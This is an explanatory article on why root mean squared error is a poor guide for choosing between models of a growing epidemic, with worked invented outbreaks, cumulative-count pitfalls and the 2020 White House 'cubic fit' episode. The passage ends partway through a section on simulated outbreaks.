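# Why root mean squared error is a poor guide for choosing between models of a growing epidemic

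## What do an epidemic curve and RMSE each measure?

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures, as a single number, how far a model's values lie from the observed ones. For an epidemic, the observed values are usually counts of reported cases, and a model is any formula or simulation that gives a count for each date. Researchers often compute RMSE for several models and prefer the one with the lowest. While an epidemic is still growing, this can be a serious mistake, because the model with the lowest RMSE may follow the last few weeks closely and then overshoot the point where growth slows or reverses.

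RMSE can be a poor guide to choosing between models of a growing epidemic for several reasons. Squaring lets the largest errors dominate, and these tend to be in the latest counts. Many modellers fit running totals, which smooth out changes in the daily numbers. They often test a curve on the same data they fitted it to. The early data may also hold little information about the epidemic's turning point.

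### New cases and running totals

*Incidence* is the number of new cases that health authorities report in a day or a week. The *cumulative count* is the running total of all cases so far. Here are both for an invented outbreak of ten weeks:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
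| Cumulative count | 10 | 30 | 70 | 140 | 230 | 310 | 360 | 385 | 395 | 400 |

Incidence climbs to 90 in week 5 and then falls away. The cumulative count cannot fall, because each entry is the previous total plus the week's new cases, and the number of new cases is never below zero. In a week without cases the line would run flat. (Authorities do sometimes correct an old total downwards, but that is a change to the records.)

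The *turning point* is the time when incidence stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. Here it is the peak of the incidence curve in week 5, which is also where the cumulative curve is steepest, with the total rising by 90 in one week. The cumulative curve bends upwards before this point and flattens after it, but it keeps rising throughout. Someone who watched only the running total would see it go from 230 to 310 in week 6 and might not notice that incidence had started to fall. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) lists the height and week of the peak among the features that a forecast should get right, because both help health services estimate the burden and the time they have to prepare.

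### Exponential growth and why it ends

Each infected person can infect others, so early in an outbreak new cases tend to rise in proportion to their own number. Written as an equation,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y,$$

where $y$ is incidence, $t$ is time and $r$ is the *growth rate*. The solution is $y(t) = y_0e^{rt}$, where $y_0$ is incidence at the start. For the doubling time $T$, set $e^{rT} = 2$, which gives $T = \ln 2/r$, or about $0.69/r$. The invented outbreak doubles every week at first, so its growth rate is about 0.69 per week.

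Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) shows roughly this pattern in the cumulative Ebola cases of the 2014–16 outbreak in western Africa and in influenza deaths in Philadelphia in 1918. The pattern appears in cumulative counts as well as in incidence because the running total of an exponential curve is, apart from a constant, another exponential with the same growth rate $r$.

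The growth does not last, and the standard explanation starts from the SIR model. It divides a population into fractions who are susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta SI, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta SI - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which infectious people pass on the disease and $\gamma$ is the rate at which they recover. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1 and $I$ grows at a rate close to $\beta - \gamma$. As more people are infected, $S$ falls, and so does the growth rate, $\beta S - \gamma$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ per day, the infectious group at first doubles about every seven days, and it stops growing when $S$ falls to two thirds. Incidence, which is $\beta SI$, peaks slightly before that.

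Ma simulated an outbreak with these two rates among 10,000 people, adding a short latent period between infection and infectiousness. Incidence peaked in week 13. Ma then fitted exponential curves to the first three weeks, the first four, and so on up to the peak. Over the longer periods, each added week lowered the estimated growth rate, because the true rate was falling. Over the shorter periods, the estimate depended on a few small counts, which chance affects strongly. Ma knows of no reliable rule for choosing the last week to include.

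The invented outbreak slows in the same way. Its growth rate is 0.56 from week 3 to week 4 (the natural logarithm of 70/40), 0.25 the next week, and −0.12 the week after. The growth rate is already falling while incidence still rises, and it crosses zero when incidence peaks.

A shortage of susceptible people is only one thing that can slow an epidemic. People stay at home when they hear of an outbreak, and governments close schools or require masks. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, point out that the effect of a mask mandate varies with how many people comply and how well the masks work. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, describe how a forecast of a large outbreak can prompt an intervention that prevents the outbreak, which is a success for public health but makes the forecast look wrong.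 Case counts alone can hardly show when an epidemic will turn if the timing depends on a decision that nobody has yet made.

### The rival curves

Someone with a few weeks of data has many curves to choose from. These are the usual candidates, written for the cumulative count $C(t)$:

| Curve | Formula | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $C_0e^{rt}$ | None |
| Logistic | $K/(1+e^{-r(t-t_0)})$ | At $t_0$, when $C = K/2$ |
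| Gompertz | $K\exp(-e^{-a(t-t_0)})$ | At $t_0$, when $C = K/e$, about 37% of $K$ |
| Polynomial | $a_0 + a_1t + \dots + a_mt^m$ | Depends on the coefficients; there may be none |
| SIR | $P(1-S(t))$ in a population of $P$, solved by computer | When $S - I = \gamma/\beta$ |

In the logistic and Gompertz curves, $K$ is the final size of the outbreak. The logistic curve obeys $dC/dt = rC(1 - C/K)$, so growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the total $C$ approaches $K$. New cases fall at the same pace as they rose. The Gompertz curve obeys $dC/dt = aC\ln(K/C)$. Its new cases peak at a smaller fraction of $K$ and take longer to die away. A polynomial makes no assumptions about how disease spreads. With enough terms it can fit almost any past data, but beyond the data it eventually rises or falls without limit, and a running total cannot fall.

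Lauer and colleagues call models like SIR mechanistic, because they describe how infection spreads, and contrast them with statistical models, which extend the patterns of past data. The distinction isn't sharp. For example, a simple growth model in which new cases rise and fall along a parabola performed best in a challenge to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in the Americas. The logistic equation gives the same kind of parabola when new cases are plotted against the running total.

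*Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* uses a fixed-shape growth curve of this general kind because it can extend beyond the data, while accepting that a rigid formula fits them less flexibly. In-sample error reflects the loss of fit but not the ability to extrapolate.

### How RMSE works

To compute RMSE, subtract each observed count from the model's value, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root:

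$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is an observed count, $\hat y_i$ the model's value for the same date, and $n$ the number of dates. Take the first four weeks of the invented outbreak, 10, 20, 40 and 70, and a model that gives 11, 19, 43 and 65. The errors are 1, −1, 3 and −5. Their squares add up to 36, the average is 9, and the RMSE is 3 cases per week. The mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is 2.5.

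Another model doubles each time, predicting 10, 20, 40 and 80. It is exactly right three times and off by 10 once, so its MAE is again 2.5, but its RMSE is 5. One large miss raises RMSE more than several small ones of the same total size, and in an epidemic the large misses tend to come when counts are high. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), on forecasts of hand, foot and mouth disease, says that RMSE differs from MAE by putting more weight on big misses around the peak.

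One advantage of RMSE, which *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* mentions, is that it has the same units as the data, so a health official can read it as a number of cases. It is also easy to minimise. Calculus directly gives the best straight line through the logarithms of the counts. A computer has to search for the best exponential curve through the raw counts, but the search is routine.

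RMSE also has a statistical justification if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$ on every date. The probability of a set of errors $e_i$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\sum e_i^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is greatest when the sum of squares is smallest, so the curve with the lowest RMSE also makes the observed data most probable. Ma doubts that epidemics meet these conditions. This week's patients infect next week's, so the counts are not independent, and the spread of a count usually depends on its average size. Ma instead uses probability distributions made for counts, such as the Poisson.

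Tabataba and colleagues class RMSE among the measures that penalise extreme deviations and protect poorly against outliers. *A Deep Learning Approach for Dengue Fever Prediction in Malaysia* is wrong to recommend it as robust to outliers, though its other reasons, that RMSE is well established and easy to interpret, are fair.

### How common it is

RMSE is close to a default in this field. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) describes it as the historically standard kind of score for single-number forecasts. In a survey of data-driven epidemic forecasting, Rodríguez and colleagues found that MAE and RMSE were the preferred measures for forecasts of future incidence and peak height. They add that official evaluations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention usually give more weight to forecasts that state probabilities. They also note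 that several early COVID-19 papers forecast cumulative counts, a practice the agency later dropped from its dashboards.

*A systematic review of dengue outbreak prediction models* (Leung, Islam and colleagues, 2023) examined 99 models from 64 studies, and its summary lists RMSE as the most frequent performance measure, with 11 models. That number is small because reporting was so uneven, and it is probably too low, since the review's study-by-study list shows RMSE in 15 entries. The same list shows the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, in 17 entries, although the summary counts only one model. The review is therefore better evidence that RMSE is common in dengue prediction than it is of any exact share.

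England's COVID-19 alert system compared daily cases in 316 local areas with the numbers that an algorithm expected. Nobody knew for certain when true surges had occurred, so *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* could not calculate how many the system had caught, and instead assessed its 14-day predictions by RMSE. That was a reasonable substitute, but RMSE measures the size of prediction errors rather than how well a system detects surges. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark for epidemic forecasting, warns that conventional measures can mislead when the data have shifting trends or many zeros, and reports RMSE alongside several others.

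### Fitting, choosing and forecasting

Much of the confusion about RMSE comes from its having three jobs under one name.

The first is fitting, in which a modeller who has chosen a logistic curve, say, finds values for $K$, $r$ and $t_0$. Least squares picks the values with the smallest sum of squared errors, which also have the smallest RMSE. Other measures can be used instead. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calibrates its mechanistic models with a percentage error and reserves RMSE for the forecasts. But Lauer and colleagues advise fitting a model with a criterion close to the one later used to judge it.

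Choosing between models is a separate task, in which one compares the best-fitting logistic curve with the best-fitting Gompertz curve or polynomial. A low RMSE may only reflect a model's flexibility. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, which gives an RMSE of zero. The ranking can also depend on the error measure. When Tabataba and colleagues scored six versions of one influenza model on the peak of the 2013–14 season in one US region, the third version had a lower MAE than the sixth (3,263 against 3,311) but a higher RMSE (5,147 against 4,949).

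To judge a forecast, one has to wait for the outcome or hold back some data. Error on the data used to fit a model is *in-sample* error, and error on other data is *out-of-sample* error. Both are calculated the same way, and *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (2025) applies one RMSE formula to either period. The results can be very different. An exponential curve fitted to weeks 1 to 3 of the invented outbreak passes exactly through the counts of 10, 20 and 40, so its in-sample RMSE is zero. For weeks 4 to 6 it predicts 80, 160 and 320, but the true counts are 70, 90 and 80. The out-of-sample RMSE is 144 cases per week, more than the outbreak produced in any week.

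Real data show a milder version of the same gap. Lauer and colleagues forecast yearly dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces with 202 candidate models, which differed in their covariates, the variables used as predictors. On the data from 2000 to 2009, the model with the lowest in-sample error had 14 covariates. When they left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others, the best model had five. They then tested that model and a simpler one with a single covariate on data from 2010 to 2014, and the simpler one had the lower error. They measured absolute error on logarithms, so the problem is not limited to RMSE.

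Many studies hold back data to test their models. *Epidemiological Characteristics and Incidence Trends of Hemorrhagic Fever With Renal Syndrome* fits its models to cases in Shandong, China, from 2010 to 2023 and computes RMSE on 2024 cases. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* reports RMSE separately for each forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches) and includes a baseline that repeats the last observed value. But only three of the 19 forecasting studies that *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* appraised reported an explicit test on later, unseen data, and 20 of the 99 dengue models that Leung and colleagues reviewed had no validation.

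## Why does RMSE favour a curve that matches the latest counts?

RMSE measures errors as numbers of cases, and most cases in a growing epidemic are recent. A model that is 10% too low misses by 10 cases when the count is 100, and by 320 when the count is 3,200. After squaring, the later error adds about a thousand times as much to the total. A curve's RMSE therefore depends largely on how closely it matches the latest counts.

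A flexible curve can also match the latest counts without growing the way the epidemic grows. Changing the scale corrects the weighting but does not solve this problem.

### How quickly the weight shifts

Suppose the counts grow as $y(t) = y_0e^{rt}$ and a model is always wrong by the same fraction $c$. Its error on date $t$ is $c\,y_0e^{rt}$, and the squared error is

$$c^2y_0^2\,e^{2rt}.$$

The squared error grows at twice the rate of the epidemic. With $r = 0.2$ per day, cases double every 3.5 days and the squared error doubles every 1.7 days.

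Going back in time, each day's squared error is smaller than the next day's by a factor of $e^{-2r}$, so the contributions form a geometric series. In a long record, the last $k$ days supply a share of

$$1 - e^{-2rk}$$

of the total. For $r = 0.2$ and $k = 7$ this is $1 - e^{-2.8}$, or about 94%. The last day alone supplies a third. In a record of four weeks, the first 21 days share the remaining 6%, so a model could be badly wrong about most of the outbreak's history at little cost to its RMSE. The effect is weaker in a slow epidemic. If cases double every two weeks, the last seven days supply about half.

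These figures assume a constant percentage error. A model with the wrong growth rate has a percentage error that itself grows in time, which pushes even more of the total towards the end. Other ways of measuring the error spread the weight differently. Here are the shares for the same constant percentage error, over 28 days at $r = 0.2$:

| Measure of error | Growth of each day's contribution | Share of the last 7 days |
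|---|---|---|
| Squared error in cases | $e^{2rt}$ | 94% |
| Squared error divided by the expected count | $e^{rt}$ | 76% |
| Squared error in logarithms | None | 25% |

Late counts should get some extra weight. If chance variation follows the Poisson distribution, a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, and one that averages 3,200 by about 57, or less than 2%. The larger count is therefore a better guide to the size of the epidemic, and weighting errors in the logarithms equally ignores this. Dividing each squared error by the expected count accounts for it. Without that division, squared error in cases gives late counts more weight than the Poisson distribution justifies.

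Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, present least squares as a straightforward way to estimate a model's parameters without making many assumptions. Ma argues that the method implicitly assumes that a gap of 50 cases matters equally on every date, that the order of the dates does not matter, and that overshooting is as bad as undershooting. In Ma's simulated outbreak, fitting an exponential curve to the raw counts could give a different growth rate from fitting one to their logarithms. Because real growth slows, the later counts depart furthest from exponential growth, and the raw-count fit follows them more closely than the logarithmic fit does.

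Modellers who work with real data give similar warnings. *Example of applying Least Squares, Poisson likelihood, and Negative Binomial likelihood fitting*, a teaching module, advises against least squares for influenza counts that range from a few to hundreds per period. *A Retrospective Study of the Effects of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on Influenza* notes that fitting only the cumulative cases would favour the later points of an outbreak, and also fits the weekly new cases.

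### Two models of the same six weeks

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The cumulative count of an outbreak doubles every week for six weeks, from 100 to 3,200. Model A is an exponential curve with the right growth rate, but it is 10% too low throughout. Model B is the cubic polynomial with the smallest sum of squared errors,

$$C(t) = 89.7 + 210.4t - 107.9t^2 + 38.0t^3,$$

where $t$ is the number of weeks since the first count. The entries for weeks 7 to 10 show what happens if the doubling continues.

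| Week | Count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 | 230 |
| 3 | 400 | 360 | 383 |
| 4 | 800 | 720 | 775 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,440 | 1,634 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 2,880 | 3,189 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 5,760 | 5,667 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 11,520 | 9,295 |
| 9 | 25,600 | 23,040 | 14,302 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 46,080 | 20,916 |

Over the first six weeks, model A has an RMSE of about 151 cases and model B of about 23, so anyone choosing by RMSE would pick B.

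Three quarters of A's squared error comes from week 6, so an exact fit in that week would lower its RMSE much more than an exact fit in all five earlier weeks. A's RMSE would be 75 if it were exactly right in week 6 and 10% low in the other weeks, but 131 if it were exactly right in the first five weeks and 10% low in week 6.

The forecasts reverse the ranking. Model B is 11% low after one week, 27% after two, 44% after three and 59% after four, while Model A stays 10% low. The true count doubles each week, but B's weekly multiplier is 1.95 from week 5 to week 6, then 1.78, 1.64, 1.54 and 1.46, and it keeps falling towards 1. This slowdown comes entirely from B's cubic formula, as the six counts show no sign of one.

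Real epidemics do slow down, and if the total in week 10 were less than about 33,500, B would be closer than A. But this would be luck, since B would predict the same slowdown whether or not anything was holding the disease back. B's weekly new cases also keep rising forever after the second week, so neither model can predict a peak.

The example is also unkind to A on purpose. The counts double exactly, so a modeller who fitted an exponential curve by least squares would find the perfect one, with an RMSE of zero. Model A stands for a model with the right growth and the wrong level, perhaps because the modeller took the share of infections that get reported from an earlier outbreak. (Errors in running totals also depend on one another, which is a further problem with cumulative data.)

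What if one takes logarithms first? A's error is then the same every week, $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.105, so its RMSE on the log scale is 0.105. B's largest error is now in week 2, where it gives 230 instead of 200, and its RMSE is about 0.076. B's lead shrinks a great deal, but B still wins. Scoring the later weeks separately shows why:

| RMSE | Weeks 1–6, cases | Weeks 1–6, logs | Weeks 7–10, cases | Weeks 7–10, logs |
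|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 151 | 0.105 | 2,950 | 0.105 |
| Model B | 23 | 0.076 | 16,260 | 0.56 |

B has the lower error on both the natural and logarithmic scales for the six counts used to fit it, and the higher error on both for the four later counts. Which weeks are scored therefore determines whether B is ahead, while the scale affects the size of its lead. The natural scale and in-sample testing are separate faults, so correcting one does not correct the other. There are broader reasons to score logarithms, but this example does not demonstrate them.

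### What the extra coefficients do

Model B has four coefficients to fit six counts. Adding a term to a polynomial can never raise its least-squares error on the data, because the fitting procedure could set the new coefficient to zero. For the six counts above, the best straight line has an RMSE of 459, the best parabola 127, the best cubic 23, and the best quartic 2.6. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, as many as there are counts, so its RMSE is zero.

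Even the parabola has a lower RMSE than model A, which scores 151. But the parabola's running total of cases falls from 204 in week 1 to 71 in week 2, which is impossible. RMSE does not reflect this because the impossible part of the curve is in the early weeks, where the numbers are small.

On these perfectly regular counts the extra terms improve the forecast too. The polynomial of degree five predicts 38,200 for week 10, which is closer to 51,200 than the cubic's 20,916. Real counts are never so regular, though, and the extra terms make a forecast very sensitive to small irregularities. Suppose a batch of late reports raises the count for week 6 by 5%, to 3,360. Here is what happens to each forecast for week 10:

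- An exponential curve, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms, rises by about 5%.
- The cubic rises by 12%.
- The polynomial of degree five rises by 53%, to 58,360. Had the count been 5% lower instead, it would have predicted 18,040.

The degree-five curve has an RMSE of zero in all of these cases, so its in-sample error is no help in deciding which forecast to believe. Penalties for extra parameters and tests on held-out data are designed to address this problem.

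### The White House's "cubic fit"

On 5 May 2020 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, posted a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths on Twitter. As The Correspondent describes it, a black line showed the recorded deaths, and three curves showed projections by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Kevin Hassett, an economist and White House adviser, produced a red line labelled "cubic fit". The *Washington Post* had already reported that Hassett's model showed deaths "essentially going to zero by May 15" (quoted in Mediaite's *FLASHBACK*, 2020).

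StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, gives a formula for the red curve and credits Lucy D'Agostino McGowan with duplicating it:

$$\ln(\text{deaths} + 0.5) = -0.0000393t^3 + 0.00804t^2 - 0.329t - 0.865,$$

where $t$ is the day of the year. For 15 May, day 136, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which gives roughly 70 deaths. By the end of May the formula gives none.

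At first, people disagreed about the method. The Correspondent reports that the sociologist Kieran Healy thought a plain cubic would have gone below zero in May, and suspected that someone had drawn the last few dots by hand. The epidemiologist Carl Bergstrom suggested a cubic spline, which joins several cubics together, and later the exponential of a quadratic. But in Three-Toed Sloth's *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), the statistician Cosma Shalizi also imitated the chart with a cubic fitted to the logarithm of daily deaths, while calling it blind curve-fitting.

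If the logarithmic version is right, taking logarithms had already removed the $e^{2rt}$ weighting, so the problem was instead the cubic's behaviour beyond the data. When the coefficient of $t^3$ is negative, the logarithm must eventually fall without limit, taking predicted deaths to zero. Had the coefficient been positive, predicted deaths would eventually have grown without limit. Lumley points out that the formula also fails backwards in time, giving about 33 million deaths for the single day of 1 December 2019. The fitting process does not distinguish the future from the past, so there was little more reason to trust the curve for late May than for December.

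Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020) shows that the forecast from a cubic, which has one more parameter than a parabola, is very sensitive to the start date of the data. A modeller who chooses that date carefully can produce quite different forecasts from the same death counts. The article's curves are only illustrations, but the polynomials above are similarly sensitive to a single count.

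Hassett defended the curve as a fit to data. He said on CNN that smoothing "wiggly data" lets the eye compare it with someone else's model (Raw Story, *White House economic adviser struggles to explain his pandemic 'model'*, 2020). He told *The New York Times* that he had used "just a canned function in Excel, a cubic polynomial" (Business Insider, *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'*, 2020). In the same interview, he said that the dots near zero were not a prediction (quoted in *There are viral disease models*).

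This is a reasonable defence of smoothing. Recorded deaths dipped every weekend because offices reported fewer of them, and Lumley agrees that a smooth curve could help people see past those dips. But smoothing doesn't require plotting points after the last observation, and the chart extended the red line into the future beside three real projections, so it's understandable that people read it as a fourth.

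It is less clear how much anyone relied on the model. Dyer wrote in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news article, that a White House task force on reopening the economy had reportedly used it. Business Insider reports that Larry Kudlow, then director of the National Economic Council, denied that the model had changed any decision.

Deaths had plateaued at about 1,900 a day, according to Dyer. In *Cases in the U.S.* (2020), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 1,325 new deaths for 15 May and a total of 87,315. Nine days later the total on the CDC page was 97,669, so more than 10,000 more people had died during a period when the curve showed almost no deaths.

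Some of this was knowable on 5 May. The economist Justin Wolfers told Vice that the country was finding about 20,000 new cases a day and that death could follow infection by about two weeks. Many of the people who would die in mid-May were therefore already infected. A curve fitted only to past deaths doesn't use that information, and leaving it out need not raise the curve's in-sample RMSE.

The episode differs from the six-week example in that Hassett defended the curve by saying it followed the data, without citing an RMSE or comparing the curve's score with a rival's. Both cases, however, involve relying on a close fit to make a forecast.

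### Does maximum likelihood give a different answer?

In *Systematic comparison of epidemic growth patterns using two different estimation approaches*, Lee, Roosa and Chowell (2020) found that replacing least squares with a method with better weights usually made little difference to the results for real outbreaks. The results should differ if least squares gives too much weight to late counts.

They compared least squares with Poisson maximum likelihood, which assumes Poisson counts and picks the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. For small errors, maximum likelihood is then nearly the same as least squares with each squared error divided by the expected count, so a constant percentage error contributes in proportion to $e^{rt}$ instead of $e^{2rt}$.

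The model was the generalised-growth model,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC^p,$$

in which $C$ is the cumulative count and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. (Here $r$ equals the growth rate only when $p = 1$.) If $p = 1$ growth is exponential, and if $p = 0$ the number of new cases is constant. In between, new cases keep rising but more slowly than an exponential. Lee and colleagues fitted the model to incidence during the rising phase only. Their diseases included Ebola, Zika, measles, cholera, plague, smallpox, influenza and foot-and-mouth disease.

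They fitted 23 distinct outbreaks, four of them at three different lengths, which gave 31 fits. They describe these as 31 outbreaks. For each fit, they simulated 500 new datasets from the best curve and estimated the parameters again on each one to get 95% confidence intervals.

In 29 of the 31 fits, the two methods gave similar estimates with overlapping intervals. Across all the fits, the logarithms of their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 for both $r$ and $p$. The 95% prediction intervals contained more than 80% of the counts in 21 fits by least squares and 20 by likelihood. These were the counts used for fitting, so this result doesn't show how well the models forecast.

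The two exceptions were Ebola in Montserrado, Liberia, in 2014 and measles in London in 1948:

| Outbreak | Estimate of $p$, least squares | Estimate of $p$, likelihood | Counts inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Montserrado | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.00) | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) | 50% and 80% |
| Measles, London | 0.51 (0.47 to 0.55) | 0.44 (0.43 to 0.47) | 44% with both |

In Montserrado, growth looks either almost exponential or clearly slower, depending on the method. Lee and colleagues suspect that the upper limit of 1 on $p$ restricted the estimate there, especially for least squares. For both outbreaks, they found that the model's errors followed a pattern over time instead of scattering at random, a sign that the curve has the wrong shape.

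Maximum likelihood gives the lower RMSE in 14 of the 31 cases. This should be impossible if both methods searched the same family of curves and the least-squares search succeeded, because least squares by definition finds the lowest RMSE that a family can reach. Perhaps the least-squares search sometimes stopped before reaching the best fit, or the reported RMSE belongs to a slightly different curve. Either way, the parameter estimates are better evidence than the RMSE comparison.

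The main finding is still credible. When a curve has the right shape, its errors are small and random, and most reasonable weights give nearly the same parameters. Weights matter when the shape is wrong, because the curve must then miss some of the data and the weights determine which part. *Forecasting the final disease size* reported a similar result for the West African Ebola epidemic, using weighted least squares that divided each squared error in the cumulative count by the model's number of new cases. The weighting hardly changed the estimates, but it improved the pattern of errors and the forecast intervals for the final size.

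The study is good evidence that least squares does not always ruin a fit, but weaker evidence against the case that RMSE is a poor way to choose between models. Lee and colleagues estimated the parameters of one model and did not compare rival models or score forecasts. Someone choosing between an exponential, a logistic and a cubic curve also knows that at least two of them have the wrong shape.

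The latest count had a large effect on Lee and colleagues' estimates for Ebola in Margibi, Liberia. Least squares, which gives late counts more weight than maximum likelihood does, put $p$ at 0.98 (nearly exponential growth) with nine weeks of data and at 0.75 (clearly slower growth) with ten, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The maximum likelihood estimate fell less, from 0.98 to 0.86. They conclude that a few more data points do not significantly affect the estimates, which is fair for most of their outbreaks but not for this one.

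## What goes wrong when the counts are cumulative?

A running total contains every earlier count, so it also contains every earlier mistake. If a laboratory misses 50 cases on Monday and never finds them, the total is 50 too low from then on. The errors in the totals are therefore correlated, which violates the least-squares assumption that they are independent. Totals also keep rising while an epidemic slows, so almost any rising curve seems to fit them.

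### How errors carry over

Suppose that the error in each day's count, $\varepsilon_i$, is independent of the others and has variance $\sigma^2$. The error in the total after $t$ days is

$$E_t = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_t.$$

The variances of independent errors add up, so $E_t$ has variance $t\sigma^2$. For an earlier day $s$, the two totals share the first $s$ errors and no others, which makes their covariance $s\sigma^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

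$$\frac{s\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{t\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}.$$

The correlation between the errors in the cumulative totals is 0.98 for days 29 and 30, and still 0.71 for days 15 and 30. If the total on day 29 is too high, the total on day 30 very probably is too, so the second error adds little new evidence.

The usual formulas for uncertainty treat 30 cumulative totals as 30 independent observations, even though each total includes the errors from all earlier days. If a region averages 1,000 new cases a day for 30 days, with independent daily errors of about 100, an estimate of the daily average from the 30 daily counts will typically be off by about 18 cases. Fitting a straight line from zero through the 30 totals is nearly as good, with a typical error of about 20. But the standard least-squares formula, applied to those totals, gives a typical error of about 2, which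 is about eleven times too small.

### Why a poor model can look good

Daily counts scatter above and below a correct curve, but cumulative totals carry each day's error forward, so they drift slowly and stay on one side of the curve for long stretches. A flexible curve can bend to follow this drift, which lowers its RMSE. A curve of the wrong shape also leaves smooth, lasting gaps, so a modeller can't easily tell from the gaps whether the model is wrong or daily errors have accumulated.

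Totals also cover a wide range, which makes a model's errors look small. In the invented ten-week outbreak described earlier, weekly cases climb from 10 to 90 and fall back to 5. A straight line fitted to the running totals implies about 51 new cases every week. Yet its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, is 0.94, while a constant fitted to the weekly counts has an $R^2$ of zero.

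*Temporal patterns and geographic heterogeneity of Zika virus (ZIKV) outbreaks* reports a slightly better adjusted $R^2$ (which accounts for the number of parameters) with cumulative counts than with new cases, using data from French Polynesia and Colombia. This is weak evidence for preferring cumulative counts, because they rise so steadily that the same model will often get a higher $R^2$ on them.

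A model that fits cumulative totals closely can still forecast badly. *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* fitted several models to cumulative cases from 1997 to 2025, and all of them followed the totals closely. One of them, a Poisson model with fairly narrow confidence intervals, forecast a total for 2026 well below what the country had already reached by 1 May. However, a model of new cases might also have failed to predict a sudden large outbreak.

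### How a turn disappears into the total

Suppose an outbreak has had 5,000 cases and now has 1,000 new ones a day, growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. A modeller forecasts seven more days of growth at that rate. But people start staying at home that same day, and new cases fall at a rate of 0.1 per day. After $t$ days the forecast total is $5{,}000\,e^{0.2t}$, and the true total is $5{,}000 + 10{,}000\,(1 - e^{-0.1t})$.

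| Day | New cases per day, forecast | New cases per day, actual | Total, forecast | Total, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,221 | 905 | 6,107 | 5,952 |
| 3 | 1,822 | 741 | 9,111 | 7,592 |
| 5 | 2,718 | 607 | 13,591 | 8,935 |
| 7 | 4,055 | 497 | 20,276 | 10,034 |

By day 7, the forecast of daily cases is 8.2 times too high, but the forecast of the total is only 2 times too high. On day 3, when a warning would be more useful, the daily forecast is already 2.5 times too high, but the total is off by only 20%.

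The mistake is even harder to see when the outbreak has a longer history. If there had already been 100,000 cases, the forecast total would be 1.5% too high on day 3 and less than 10% too high on day 7, at 115,276 instead of 105,034. The modeller has made the same mistake about the coming week, but it looks smaller because both totals include more old cases.

Including old cases in the counts doesn't reduce RMSE, because RMSE measures error in cases rather than as a percentage of the total. The error in the day 7 total is 10,242 cases with either history, compared with 3,558 for that day's new cases. But someone has to judge whether 10,242 is a large error, and next to a total of 105,034 it doesn't look as if the model missed a turning point.

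RMSE on cumulative totals also depends on when a mistake happens. If a seven-day forecast is 500 cases too high on the first day and exactly right about new cases afterwards, its total is wrong by 500 every day, so its RMSE is 500. If the same mistake comes on the last day instead, the RMSE is 189. On daily new cases, both forecasts have an RMSE of 189. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel, so a forecast that puts the peak in the wrong week may still end up with the right total.

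### Simulated outbreaks with known answers

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested how much the dependence matters in practice. They simulated outbreaks with a stochastic SEIR model, in which chance affects how many people become infected at each step. An SEIR model adds to the SIR model a stage in which people carry the infection but can't yet pass it on. They set the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, to 1.4, meaning that one case infects an average of 1.4 people when everyone is susceptible.

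King and colleagues simulated 1,500 outbreaks, 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise. Each outbreak began with ten infected people in a population the size of Guinea's and lasted 39 weeks. They assumed that health authorities reported one infection in five. They then took a deterministic version of the model, which always produces the same curve from the same parameters, and fitted it to each outbreak's weekly new cases and, separately, to its running totals.

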